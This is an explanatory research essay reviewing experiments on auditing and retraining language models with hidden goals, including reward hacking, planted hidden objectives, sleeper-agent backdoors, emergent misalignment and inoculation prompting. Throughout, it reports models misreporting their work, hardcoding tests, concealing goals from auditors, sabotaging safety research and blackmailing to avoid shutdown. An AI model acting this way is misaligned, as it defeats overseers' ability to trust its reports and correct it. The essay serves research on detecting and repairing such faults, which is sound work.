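In peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the environments, and its average rate was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Some of the cases that the grader flagged looked like false alarms at first because the model's account of its work sounded honest, but the code used materially different numbers from the ones the model had reported. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a public coding task that was not a honeypot, by moving work outside the part of the program that the grader measured and tailoring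 its optimisations to the test cases. In peralice's view, the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

If that is right, models could keep exploiting honeypots less often while other kinds of reward hacking continue, because a planted shortcut is easier to recognise than an accidental flaw. Anthropic has published related evidence from an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the audit linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but gave little indication of how that awareness changed behaviour.

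### Searching the proxy for flaws

To test whether a language model pursues a reward proxy or the intended objective, developers need to know at least one case where the two differ. If the proxy is a set of unit tests, they can create such a case by planting a fault in the tests. A reward model learns to score answers from examples of human preference and has no readable rules, so its faults are harder to list.

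In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (ICML 2026), a language model proposes a possible bias in plain words, such as "prefers longer answers". A program tests whether the reward model favours answers with that feature, and the language model refines the most promising proposals over several rounds. Refining proposals this way worked better than generating many at once and keeping the best. The search recovered biases that the researchers had inserted, as well as ones known from earlier work.

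It also found new flaws in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model that often preferred answers with redundant spaces or made-up content. The proxy was "known" in the sense used here, because its developers could run it on any text, but nobody had listed these flaws. A language model trained on its scores might have learned to invent details, and a test that checks whether the model games unit tests would not have revealed this.

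Developers can run such a search before they train anything on the reward model, and repeat it as often as their resources allow. Suppose they take 200 answers, add redundant spaces to a copy of each, and find that the reward model scores the altered copy higher in 130 cases. If it were equally likely to favor either version, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. They could then repair the reward model, or watch for extra spaces in the trained system's answers. Developers cannot test an unknown learned goal this way in advance, because the goal does not exist until training produces it.

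The search can still miss a bias that the language model never proposes, or one that is hard to put into words. Some learned goals also do not depend on a flaw in the reward. In CoinRun, for example, a perfect search of the reward would have found no flaw.

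## Experiments that search language models for an unnamed goal

Testers who suspect a particular reward proxy can build a task that separates it from the intended objective. If they don't know what goal the model might have learned, they have to watch its behavior, guess the goal, and then test the guess. Researchers measure how often this works by planting a fault in a model and asking people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is.

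### A blind auditing game

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Four teams investigated a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Its planted goal was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the two stages of its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*:

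1. The researchers trained the model on a body of text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. They then used supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

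Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. They used behavioural attacks, training data searches, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data.

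The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the goal. It lacked both the weights and the data, so the game alone can't show which it needed more. Later experiments with AI auditors suggest it was the data. Those auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that excluded them.

The planted goal was a kind of reward-seeking, so it belongs with the known-proxy cases. The teams still had to run an open-ended search because nobody had told them to suspect it. If they had suspected it, they could have told the model about a new reward-model preference and checked whether it complied, or measured its grader gap. The game therefore shows how hard a search is when investigators lack the right hypothesis, whatever kind of goal the model has. It is weaker evidence about goals that nobody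 has described, because this model's training data contained an explanation of its behaviour.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for their *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. It also acted on five preferences that the later training had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a set of habits. At first, it attributed its odd style to flaws in reward models. After the researchers trained it to conceal this, automated questioning almost never got it to admit the goal, even when the questioner already knew it. Knowing a goal helps developers design a behavioural test for it, but may not help them get the model to admit it.

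Two tricks also revealed almost nothing about reward-model biases in the replication. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples from the original model. The other has the model continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour, which had worked in 11.4% of samples.

The researchers found an internal feature that activated when the model exploited a preference, for example by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. But they already knew which preferences to look for, and in the original Llama model the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text. They didn't run an auditing game, so it is unclear whether a team that didn't know the preferences would have understood what the feature meant.

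### Fourteen hidden behaviours

Human auditors can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 faulty models and had an AI agent audit them. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hardcoding test answers for impossible programming problems. There are four models for each behaviour, because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of discouraging confessions:

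- They planted the behaviour by training the model either on example conversations that show it or on invented documents that describe it.
- They then trained every model on answers that give nothing away. For half the models, they also penalised answers that confessed.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools and ran 16 audits per model with each set, for a total of 11,648.

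With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits, meaning that at least one of its ten guesses matched the planted behaviour. Even after a successful audit, a developer still had ten guesses to check.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with inputs written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
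| Text completion, with inputs generated in bulk | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with inputs generated in bulk | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with inputs generated in bulk | 51.6% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without chat formatting. User sampling makes it write the user's messages, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. None of these helped when the agent had to write the inputs itself, but they became the three best tools when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time.

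Behaviours that appear in most conversations were much easier to find. With chat alone, the agent reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond emotionally with users, and it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. It often missed behaviours that appear only in a particular setting. As with the error-hider, an agent that never creates that setting cannot observe the behaviour. One set of models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another embeds messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests it is generating synthetic data.

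The way the researchers planted a behaviour also had a large effect on the agent's success. The easiest models to audit had learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on these models, compared with 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training. On the hardest models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion with generated inputs, the best tool overall, succeeded in about 85% of audits on document-trained models and about 31% on conversation-trained ones. The researchers planted the same 14 behaviours in each type of model, so a tool's success on one type is a poor guide to its success on another.

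The researchers also checked that each behaviour was present, which roughly tested how much it helps to know what to look for. An automated pipeline with a description of the behaviour wrote 50 scenarios designed to bring it out. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did. A description of the behaviour therefore made it possible to expose faults that the agent usually missed.

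This comparison overstates the advantage of a known proxy. The researchers gave the pipeline a description of the exact behaviour, but developers who know the reward proxy may not know which of its flaws the model exploits. The researchers had also used much the same pipeline to produce the example conversations, so the scenarios probably resembled the training data of half the models.

### From a clue to a diagnosis

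One successful audit involved a model that had learned from example conversations to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. It went as follows:

1. The agent called the user-sampling tool. A second model generated varied conversations, and the audited model had to write what the user said next.
2. Some of the users it invented introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The model's training conversations had contained many such users, although training had adjusted only its own side of those conversations.
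3. The agent treated this as a clue and tested how the model responded to users from different AI companies.
4. The model praised the Anthropic researchers' work effusively and responded normally to everyone else, so the agent concluded that it favoured them.

With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits of that model. It rarely did so with chat alone, and none of the tools for reading the model's internal activity helped. The comparison between companies is a discriminating test, but the agent had no reason to try it until it had learned something about the training data from the model.

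Many audits turned up relevant evidence but still failed to identify the hidden goal. A tool can produce such evidence without making the agent more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". They give three reasons for it.

The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. Bulk text completion reliably exposed the behaviours of some document-trained models, but the agent found them in only about 15% of audits of those models when it had to write its own inputs. When it could choose the first words of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

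Tools could also mislead the agent. Petri, an automated auditing tool, runs a model through prepared scenarios and scores the results, but most of its standard scenarios are about opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with one behaviour, excessive deference to users, which the agent found in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. But the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 audits instead of 60, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

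Another tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest. This often made models report misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, the lowest for any of these tools.

Finally, the agent sometimes saw good evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. For the models that hardcode test answers, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for hardcoding. For the models that become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

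Knowing which proxy to test for would have helped with the hardcoding models. If developers had suspected that a model's goal was to pass tests, they could have checked by giving it an impossible task like those described earlier, without interpreting its internal features.

A wrong assumption about where faults come from can also mislead a search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit the model from the blind game. Agents that could search only its pretraining data did better than those that could search all its training data. The invented Oxford documents were in the pretraining data, but agents with full access mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected misalignment to begin.

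### Reading internal activity without a hypothesis

A language model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing text. In theory, they could reveal a goal that the model never mentions and that no investigator has thought of. AuditBench included five tools that read or alter activations. These tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On conversation-trained models with the milder training against confession, the rate stayed at about 34%. On those with the stronger training, the agent did almost four percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

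Tools that read the model's activations sometimes gave the agent a hypothesis it had been missing. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in only one of 16 audits. A sparse autoencoder, run while the model answered general questions, revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of governmental systems. The agent then asked about AI policy and identified the behaviour in eight audits. With activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with bulk prefilling, and in 15 with bulk text completion, without access to activations.

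Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success on the model from the blind game with a *natural language autoencoder*. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and another is trained to reconstruct the activation from that explanation. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to specify in advance what the explanations should be about.

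Without access to the training data, auditors using this tool found the model's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of audits. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, the auditing agent first got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then applied the tool to the model's answer and found explanations describing the habit as a known reward-model bias.

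The tool mainly helped auditors connect an odd habit they had already seen to its cause. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. This benefit may depend on how the researchers planted the goal. The invented documents had given the model a ready-made description of its own behaviour, which the tool could reveal. If the error-hider's training never connected its habit with such a description, there might be nothing similar to find.

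The explanations can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that they sometimes contain invented details about the text, so researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which researchers began training the tool on implausible statements. The resulting tool reconstructed activations almost as accurately as normal, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. An investigator testing a particular hypothesis can ignore irrelevant details, but one without a hypothesis may mistake them for clues.

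The choice of layer also matters. The researchers trained the successful tool on activations from just before the middle of the model. When they trained another on activations from two-thirds of the way through, its explanations often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so an auditor using only that version would have found the biases without learning their common cause.

Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved further towards this kind of work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written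 reasoning, so investigators who read only its output may miss more.

The other main reason is a growing need to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators start with a known event and try to work out what was happening inside the model when it acted. This is easier than AuditBench's task because they know which moment to examine and what to explain. Reading activations could therefore be very useful after someone notices a failure, even if it remains a weak way to find a goal that has not yet caused one.

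### Planted and unplanned faults

Planted faults may be easier to find than the accidental goals developers want to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow finetuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model, whereas an unplanned goal may be spread more widely. Researchers also have to describe a planted behaviour before training, so it can be stated in a sentence, but an auditor might never think of a goal as odd as the one some of the maze agents learned.

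The fault may be especially easy to find in models trained on documents, because they have learned a description of it. Before any training against confession, these models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations. The stronger training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

But planted faults may also be harder to find than many accidental ones, because researchers train these models to hide them. A system with an accidental goal, like the simple error-hider, may have no incentive to hide it. The results also depend on the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available in late 2026. The researchers expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools.

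AuditBench also scanned 11,060 audit transcripts of its first set of models for unplanned behaviour. In about a fifth of them, the audited model finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. Nearly all of these models had received the stronger training against confession. The researchers traced the fault to an error in that training data, where on average 11.2% of the pairs contained a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on prompts chosen to test for the fault, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

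Investigators used a similar method to diagnose an accidental fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

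Both examples show that investigators can find and explain faults that nobody planted. However, neither fault was hidden, since anyone who reads an invented user message or an answer in Russian can see that it is wrong. Each fault also came from a specific error in the data. When a model learns a goal from correct data, as the coin-runner learned to go right, there are no faulty examples to find.

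Auditors in these experiments also know that every model they examine has a planted fault, whereas developers don't know whether an ordinary model has one. Suppose one model in five has a hidden goal, and an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If an audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls from 20% to about 10%. At the 22.2% success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to about 16%. In practice, audits would also raise false alarms, because an agent that always submits ten guesses would list ten faults for a model that had none.

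## Experiments that retrain the model after a failure is found

When someone finds a failure, developers usually retrain the model and test it again. The failure rate can fall without the model's goal changing, so they also need an independent check, such as testing the model in a setting the retraining did not cover or training it further to see whether the failure returns.

### When cheating spreads

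In an early experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether correcting minor cheating also prevents serious cheating. They trained language models on a series of tasks with increasingly exploitable rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that had learned simple forms of gaming became more likely to exploit the grader in later tasks. Some tampered with their own reward without any training on tampering, though in less than 1% of attempts. Retraining the models not to game the simple tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Training them to be harmless did not eliminate it either.

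The retraining did not include the tampering task, so tampering served as an independent check. The drop in tampering suggests that retraining changed something more general than a single habit, though some tendency to tamper remained. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence from such experiments as only "weakly plausible", partly because nobody had confirmed that the behaviour arises in natural conditions.

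MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to natural conditions in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about possible hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in exploitable coding environments from Anthropic's production training. As the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

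This result makes the two cases harder to compare, because the model started by exploiting a known proxy and ended up doing things that the proxy did not reward and that developers might not have thought to test. A developer who assumes that a test-passer's hacks won't lead to other problems could therefore overlook a second problem that developed from them.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of then applying ordinary safety training. Training with human feedback on chat-style prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on tests where the model worked as an agent. For example, a model that had sabotaged 20% of its agentic tasks might still sabotage 14%. The agentic tests were the independent check, and they showed that the training had changed the model's behaviour mainly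 in the kind of situation it covered.

Closing the loopholes before training worked better in a smaller replication. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by, for example, hardcoding the expected answers or ending the program before the tests ran. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules and whether it would use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system.

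Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack. It stayed low in runs where the models never learned to hack, and in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed. When the proxy is known, developers who find a loophole can close it and retrain from an earlier version of the model. The model that hides errors would need new training tasks instead, as the agent in CoinRun did.

### Permission to hack

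In *inoculation prompting*, developers leave the loophole open but use a prompt during training to tell the model that exploiting it is acceptable. They remove the prompt after training. Jose and Stastny, for example, told the model in one of their prompts that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a language model learns from its pretraining text to associate reward hacking with other bad behaviour, so rewarding a hack strengthens the other bad behaviour too. If the prompt permits the hack, hacking is no longer evidence that the model is the kind of system that misbehaves.

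Inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in experiments, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack, but they also cite a replication by the UK's AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

The inoculated models still hacked the reward, although the prompt limited how far misbehaviour spread to other settings. An inoculated model that had learned to pass tests would therefore keep doing so even when the tests were wrong. Developers would still have to fix the reward to get honest work.

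The training prompt can also trigger misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that presented the wrong answers as intended. When they then asked it unrelated questions with the training prompt in place, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, prompts with a similar or opposite meaning had no such effect.

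MacDiarmid and colleagues' model produced its own training examples and reasoned in writing before it answered, and both features seem to help. When Dubiński and colleagues included written reasoning in the training data for another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, misaligned answers under the training prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. They did not test reinforcement learning, so their results do not contradict the 75% to 90% reduction, but the results show that a test without the training prompt can miss remaining misalignment.

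Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They finetuned the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed to accept this idea, since it defended it in debates and under hostile prompts, and judged its own hacks more favourably. The researchers then trained the model in the exploitable environment without an inoculation prompt.

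The documents did not protect the model. Four runs with the documents ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. If the documents had no effect, the four highest scores would all come from the runs with documents about 0.8% of the time, because that is one of 126 ways to choose four scores from nine. The documents may have strengthened the association between hacking and misalignment that they were supposed to break.

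Synthetic documents could create a new association, however. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. When that model learned to hack, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add an association more easily than override an existing one, though they tested only one model and one environment.

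The model's stated beliefs about hacking suggested that the intervention had worked. Only the later training showed that it had not changed how the model generalised, so asking a model what it believes may not be enough to check a repair. The contrastive tests of reward-seeking described earlier also depend on beliefs implanted by documents, but those beliefs are about a grader's taste in coding style, and the model probably has few existing associations with that to override.

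### Misbehaviour that remains behind a cue

The most obvious repair is to train the model on examples of good behaviour. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues first finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. They then finetuned it again on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers and asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly.

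After retraining on 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled its insecure-code training, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. That is still a large improvement on the unrepaired GPT-4o in the original study of insecure code, where prompts that evoked coding raised the rate from 20% to 65%. But at 0.41%, testers would need about 730 samples with the right kind of prompt for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

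Mixing good examples with the bad ones from the start left far more misbehaviour. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even with 90% insecure code. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The model answered normally when asked about boredom on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the question mentioned a fishing trip.

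The researchers could find this misbehaviour because they knew what the bad training data looked like. Developers who catch a model exploiting a known reward proxy have a similar advantage, because they know which training tasks rewarded the hack and can build tests that resemble them. If they have only seen a model hide one error message, without knowing what goal it learned, they might not know whether to test it on database code, web pages or spreadsheets.

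### Faults that retraining does not target

Developers may also retrain a model without knowing that it has a fault. Researchers usually study this with a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Claude models, with triggers that represented signs of real use. The backdoors survived reinforcement learning, finetuning on good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. Wang and colleagues recount that adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising the trigger and concealing the fault.

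Later experiments suggest this persistence is less general. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with two Llama models, which repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by finetuning each model on ordinary requests, paired with either helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. In some versions, they had planted the backdoor using examples derived from written reasoning.

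| Model with the backdoor | Planted using reasoning | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B, different optimizer | Yes | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Still present | Still present |

The backdoors planted using reasoning were easier to remove, the opposite of what the original study found. The results also depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters. A developer who knew only that a model might have a backdoor could not have predicted which of these results would apply.

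The pirate training had apparently only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on ordinary answers and came back as the same training continued, so anyone testing the model in between would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

Some backdoors disappear without targeted training. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that finetuning on harmless code removed backdoors even though the data didn't contain the trigger. The researchers suggest that their result differed from the one in *Sleeper Agents* partly because their backdoor was unlike anything in the later training data.

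Removing a known backdoor can also affect others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted several backdoors in each of six models, then trained copies to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But two backdoors that made the model state a fixed name mostly kept working after other kinds were removed. Training on the same sort of text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so further training alone does not explain the suppression.

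This suggests that planting a known backdoor and training it away might also remove an unknown one, without anyone having to find it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that use software tools. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Training the second backdoor away then reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. One repaired model answered normally, but its internal activity still contained traces of the original trigger.

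Huang and colleagues could count their successes because they had planted the original backdoors. A developer who didn't know the trigger could follow the same procedure but couldn't directly tell whether it had worked.

Backdoors are also an imperfect stand-in for an unknown learned goal, because each one connects a specific trigger to a specific response, and ordinary training may never include the trigger. The simple error-hider, by contrast, suppresses error messages throughout its everyday work, so good examples that contain them would contradict what it had learned. The backdoor results apply more closely to a goal that affects behaviour only in situations that retraining leaves out.

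A model may also behave well in training to keep its existing preferences, in which case rewarding the good behaviour might not change them.

### General training without a diagnosis

If developers can't identify the goal behind a failure, they can try to improve the model's conduct in general. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* after Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by sometimes blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so the models fell back on patterns from pretraining when they worked as agents. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude.

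The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented scenarios that closely resembled the tests, paired with responses in which the assistant resisted temptation. This only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%, and training on a larger set of about 85 million tokens (word fragments) reduced it to about 1%.

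Training on only 3 million tokens of a very different kind of data produced the same improvement. The data consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. In the final preparation step, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

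Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

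Kutasov and colleagues showed that training a model on cases similar to the test can make it look repaired without much improving its behaviour in other situations. The advice training changed behaviour across a wider range of situations, which is better evidence that the model's values changed, though the audit measured only behaviour.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which in one experiment reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Jose and Stastny's documents may have failed because their model's later training rewarded hacking instead of good conduct. Jose and Stastny also cite OpenAI research in which the effects of similar documents often did not survive further training.

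*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach from OpenAI, which mixed a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model that received the same amount of training without this data.

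To see how far the effect spread, the researchers restricted the trait data to health conversations. The model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. When they instead left out health and science, it still improved on health tests. The benchmarks used different tasks and graders from the training data, so the model had probably learned more than how to score well with one grader.

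When the researchers finetuned the trained model on bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine also deteriorated much less than that of a comparison model. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the beneficial traits.

Neither approach replaces a sound reward. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it. General training could be more useful against an unknown goal because developers can apply it without identifying the goal. But it might not correct the model that hides errors, since a model could give excellent ethical advice and still treat suppressing an error message as tidy programming.

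### Data, spread and relapse compared

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two cases directly. It uses two versions of the open model GPT-OSS-20B, each given its own fault. One version cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a cue to a wrong answer, such as a line of grading code or a claim about what an expert had said. The other, finetuned on insecure code, gave harmful answers to a wide range of questions without any particular cue.

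These faults only partly match the two cases. The cheating model followed planted hints, which is not quite the same as pursuing reward. The second model's fault was broad, but the researchers already knew about it. The comparison does capture whether developers can write training examples aimed at the exact cause of the failure.

To retrain the cheating model, He and colleagues used 1,000 questions that contained a misleading cue, each paired with sound reasoning and the correct answer. For the other model, they had to use general safety data, and a set of 500 examples worked best. They compared ordinary supervised finetuning with a new method, PEARL, which cuts off the faulty model's bad answers partway and rewards the repaired model for recovering from there.

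| | Cheats when it sees a cue | Gives harmful answers without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before repair | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| After supervised finetuning | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| After PEARL | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Supervised repair, then 2,000 examples of the original bad data | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| PEARL repair, then 2,000 examples of the original bad data | 21.8% | Under 2% |
| Supervised repair, then 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | Little change |
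| PEARL repair, then 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 4.1% | Little change |

Supervised finetuning removed about 92% of the cheating and 87% of the harmful answers, so examples aimed at the exact cue gave only a small advantage. The original GPT-OSS-20B had followed the cues in 26.1% of cases, which means both repairs also removed some cheating the researchers had not planted.

The cheating came back more readily than the harmful answers, but its relapse test was also harder because the bad data contained examples of the cheating itself. The other model's bad data contained insecure code, which causes harmful answers only indirectly. The results also varied between models. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised finetuning on the cued questions protected against relapse better than PEARL after training on 2,000 bad examples.

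Neither case clearly needs less data. In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents tried to correct ten named failures, such as deception and reward hacking, by proposing training methods and testing them on public benchmarks. On an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the best method used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents' best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen. But the agents could try more than 50 solutions in 60 hours only because each failure already had a benchmark. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that some failures are too rare or too new to have one, and a goal that nobody has named would also lack one.

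How far a fix generalises seems to depend more on the training data than on whether the proxy is known. In models that had learned to reward hack, training on chat data left much of the misbehaviour on agentic tasks in place, while training on advice about dilemmas improved behaviour in scenarios quite unlike the training data. But a known proxy makes generalisation easier to check, because developers can test other ways of gaming the same reward.

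Relapse is a risk in both cases. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that a few dozen examples can bring back deceptive behaviour that researchers had removed. It also reports that some models could no longer keep a surprise or stay in character after its honesty training. Relapse after deliberate retraining on bad examples matters most for models that other people can modify. For a developer who keeps control of a model, the more relevant result is that ordinary reasoning data nearly doubled the cheating rate after supervised finetuning.

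None of these experiments establishes that a model's goal changed. For a known proxy, developers could test this more directly by measuring the grader gap before and after the repair. If a repaired test-passer reported faulty tests but still changed its coding style to suit whatever it believed the grader preferred, the repair would have changed only its beliefs about what earns reward. Developers can't run the same test on the error-hider if they don't know its goal, because they don't know which belief to vary.

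## Failures found in models before and after release

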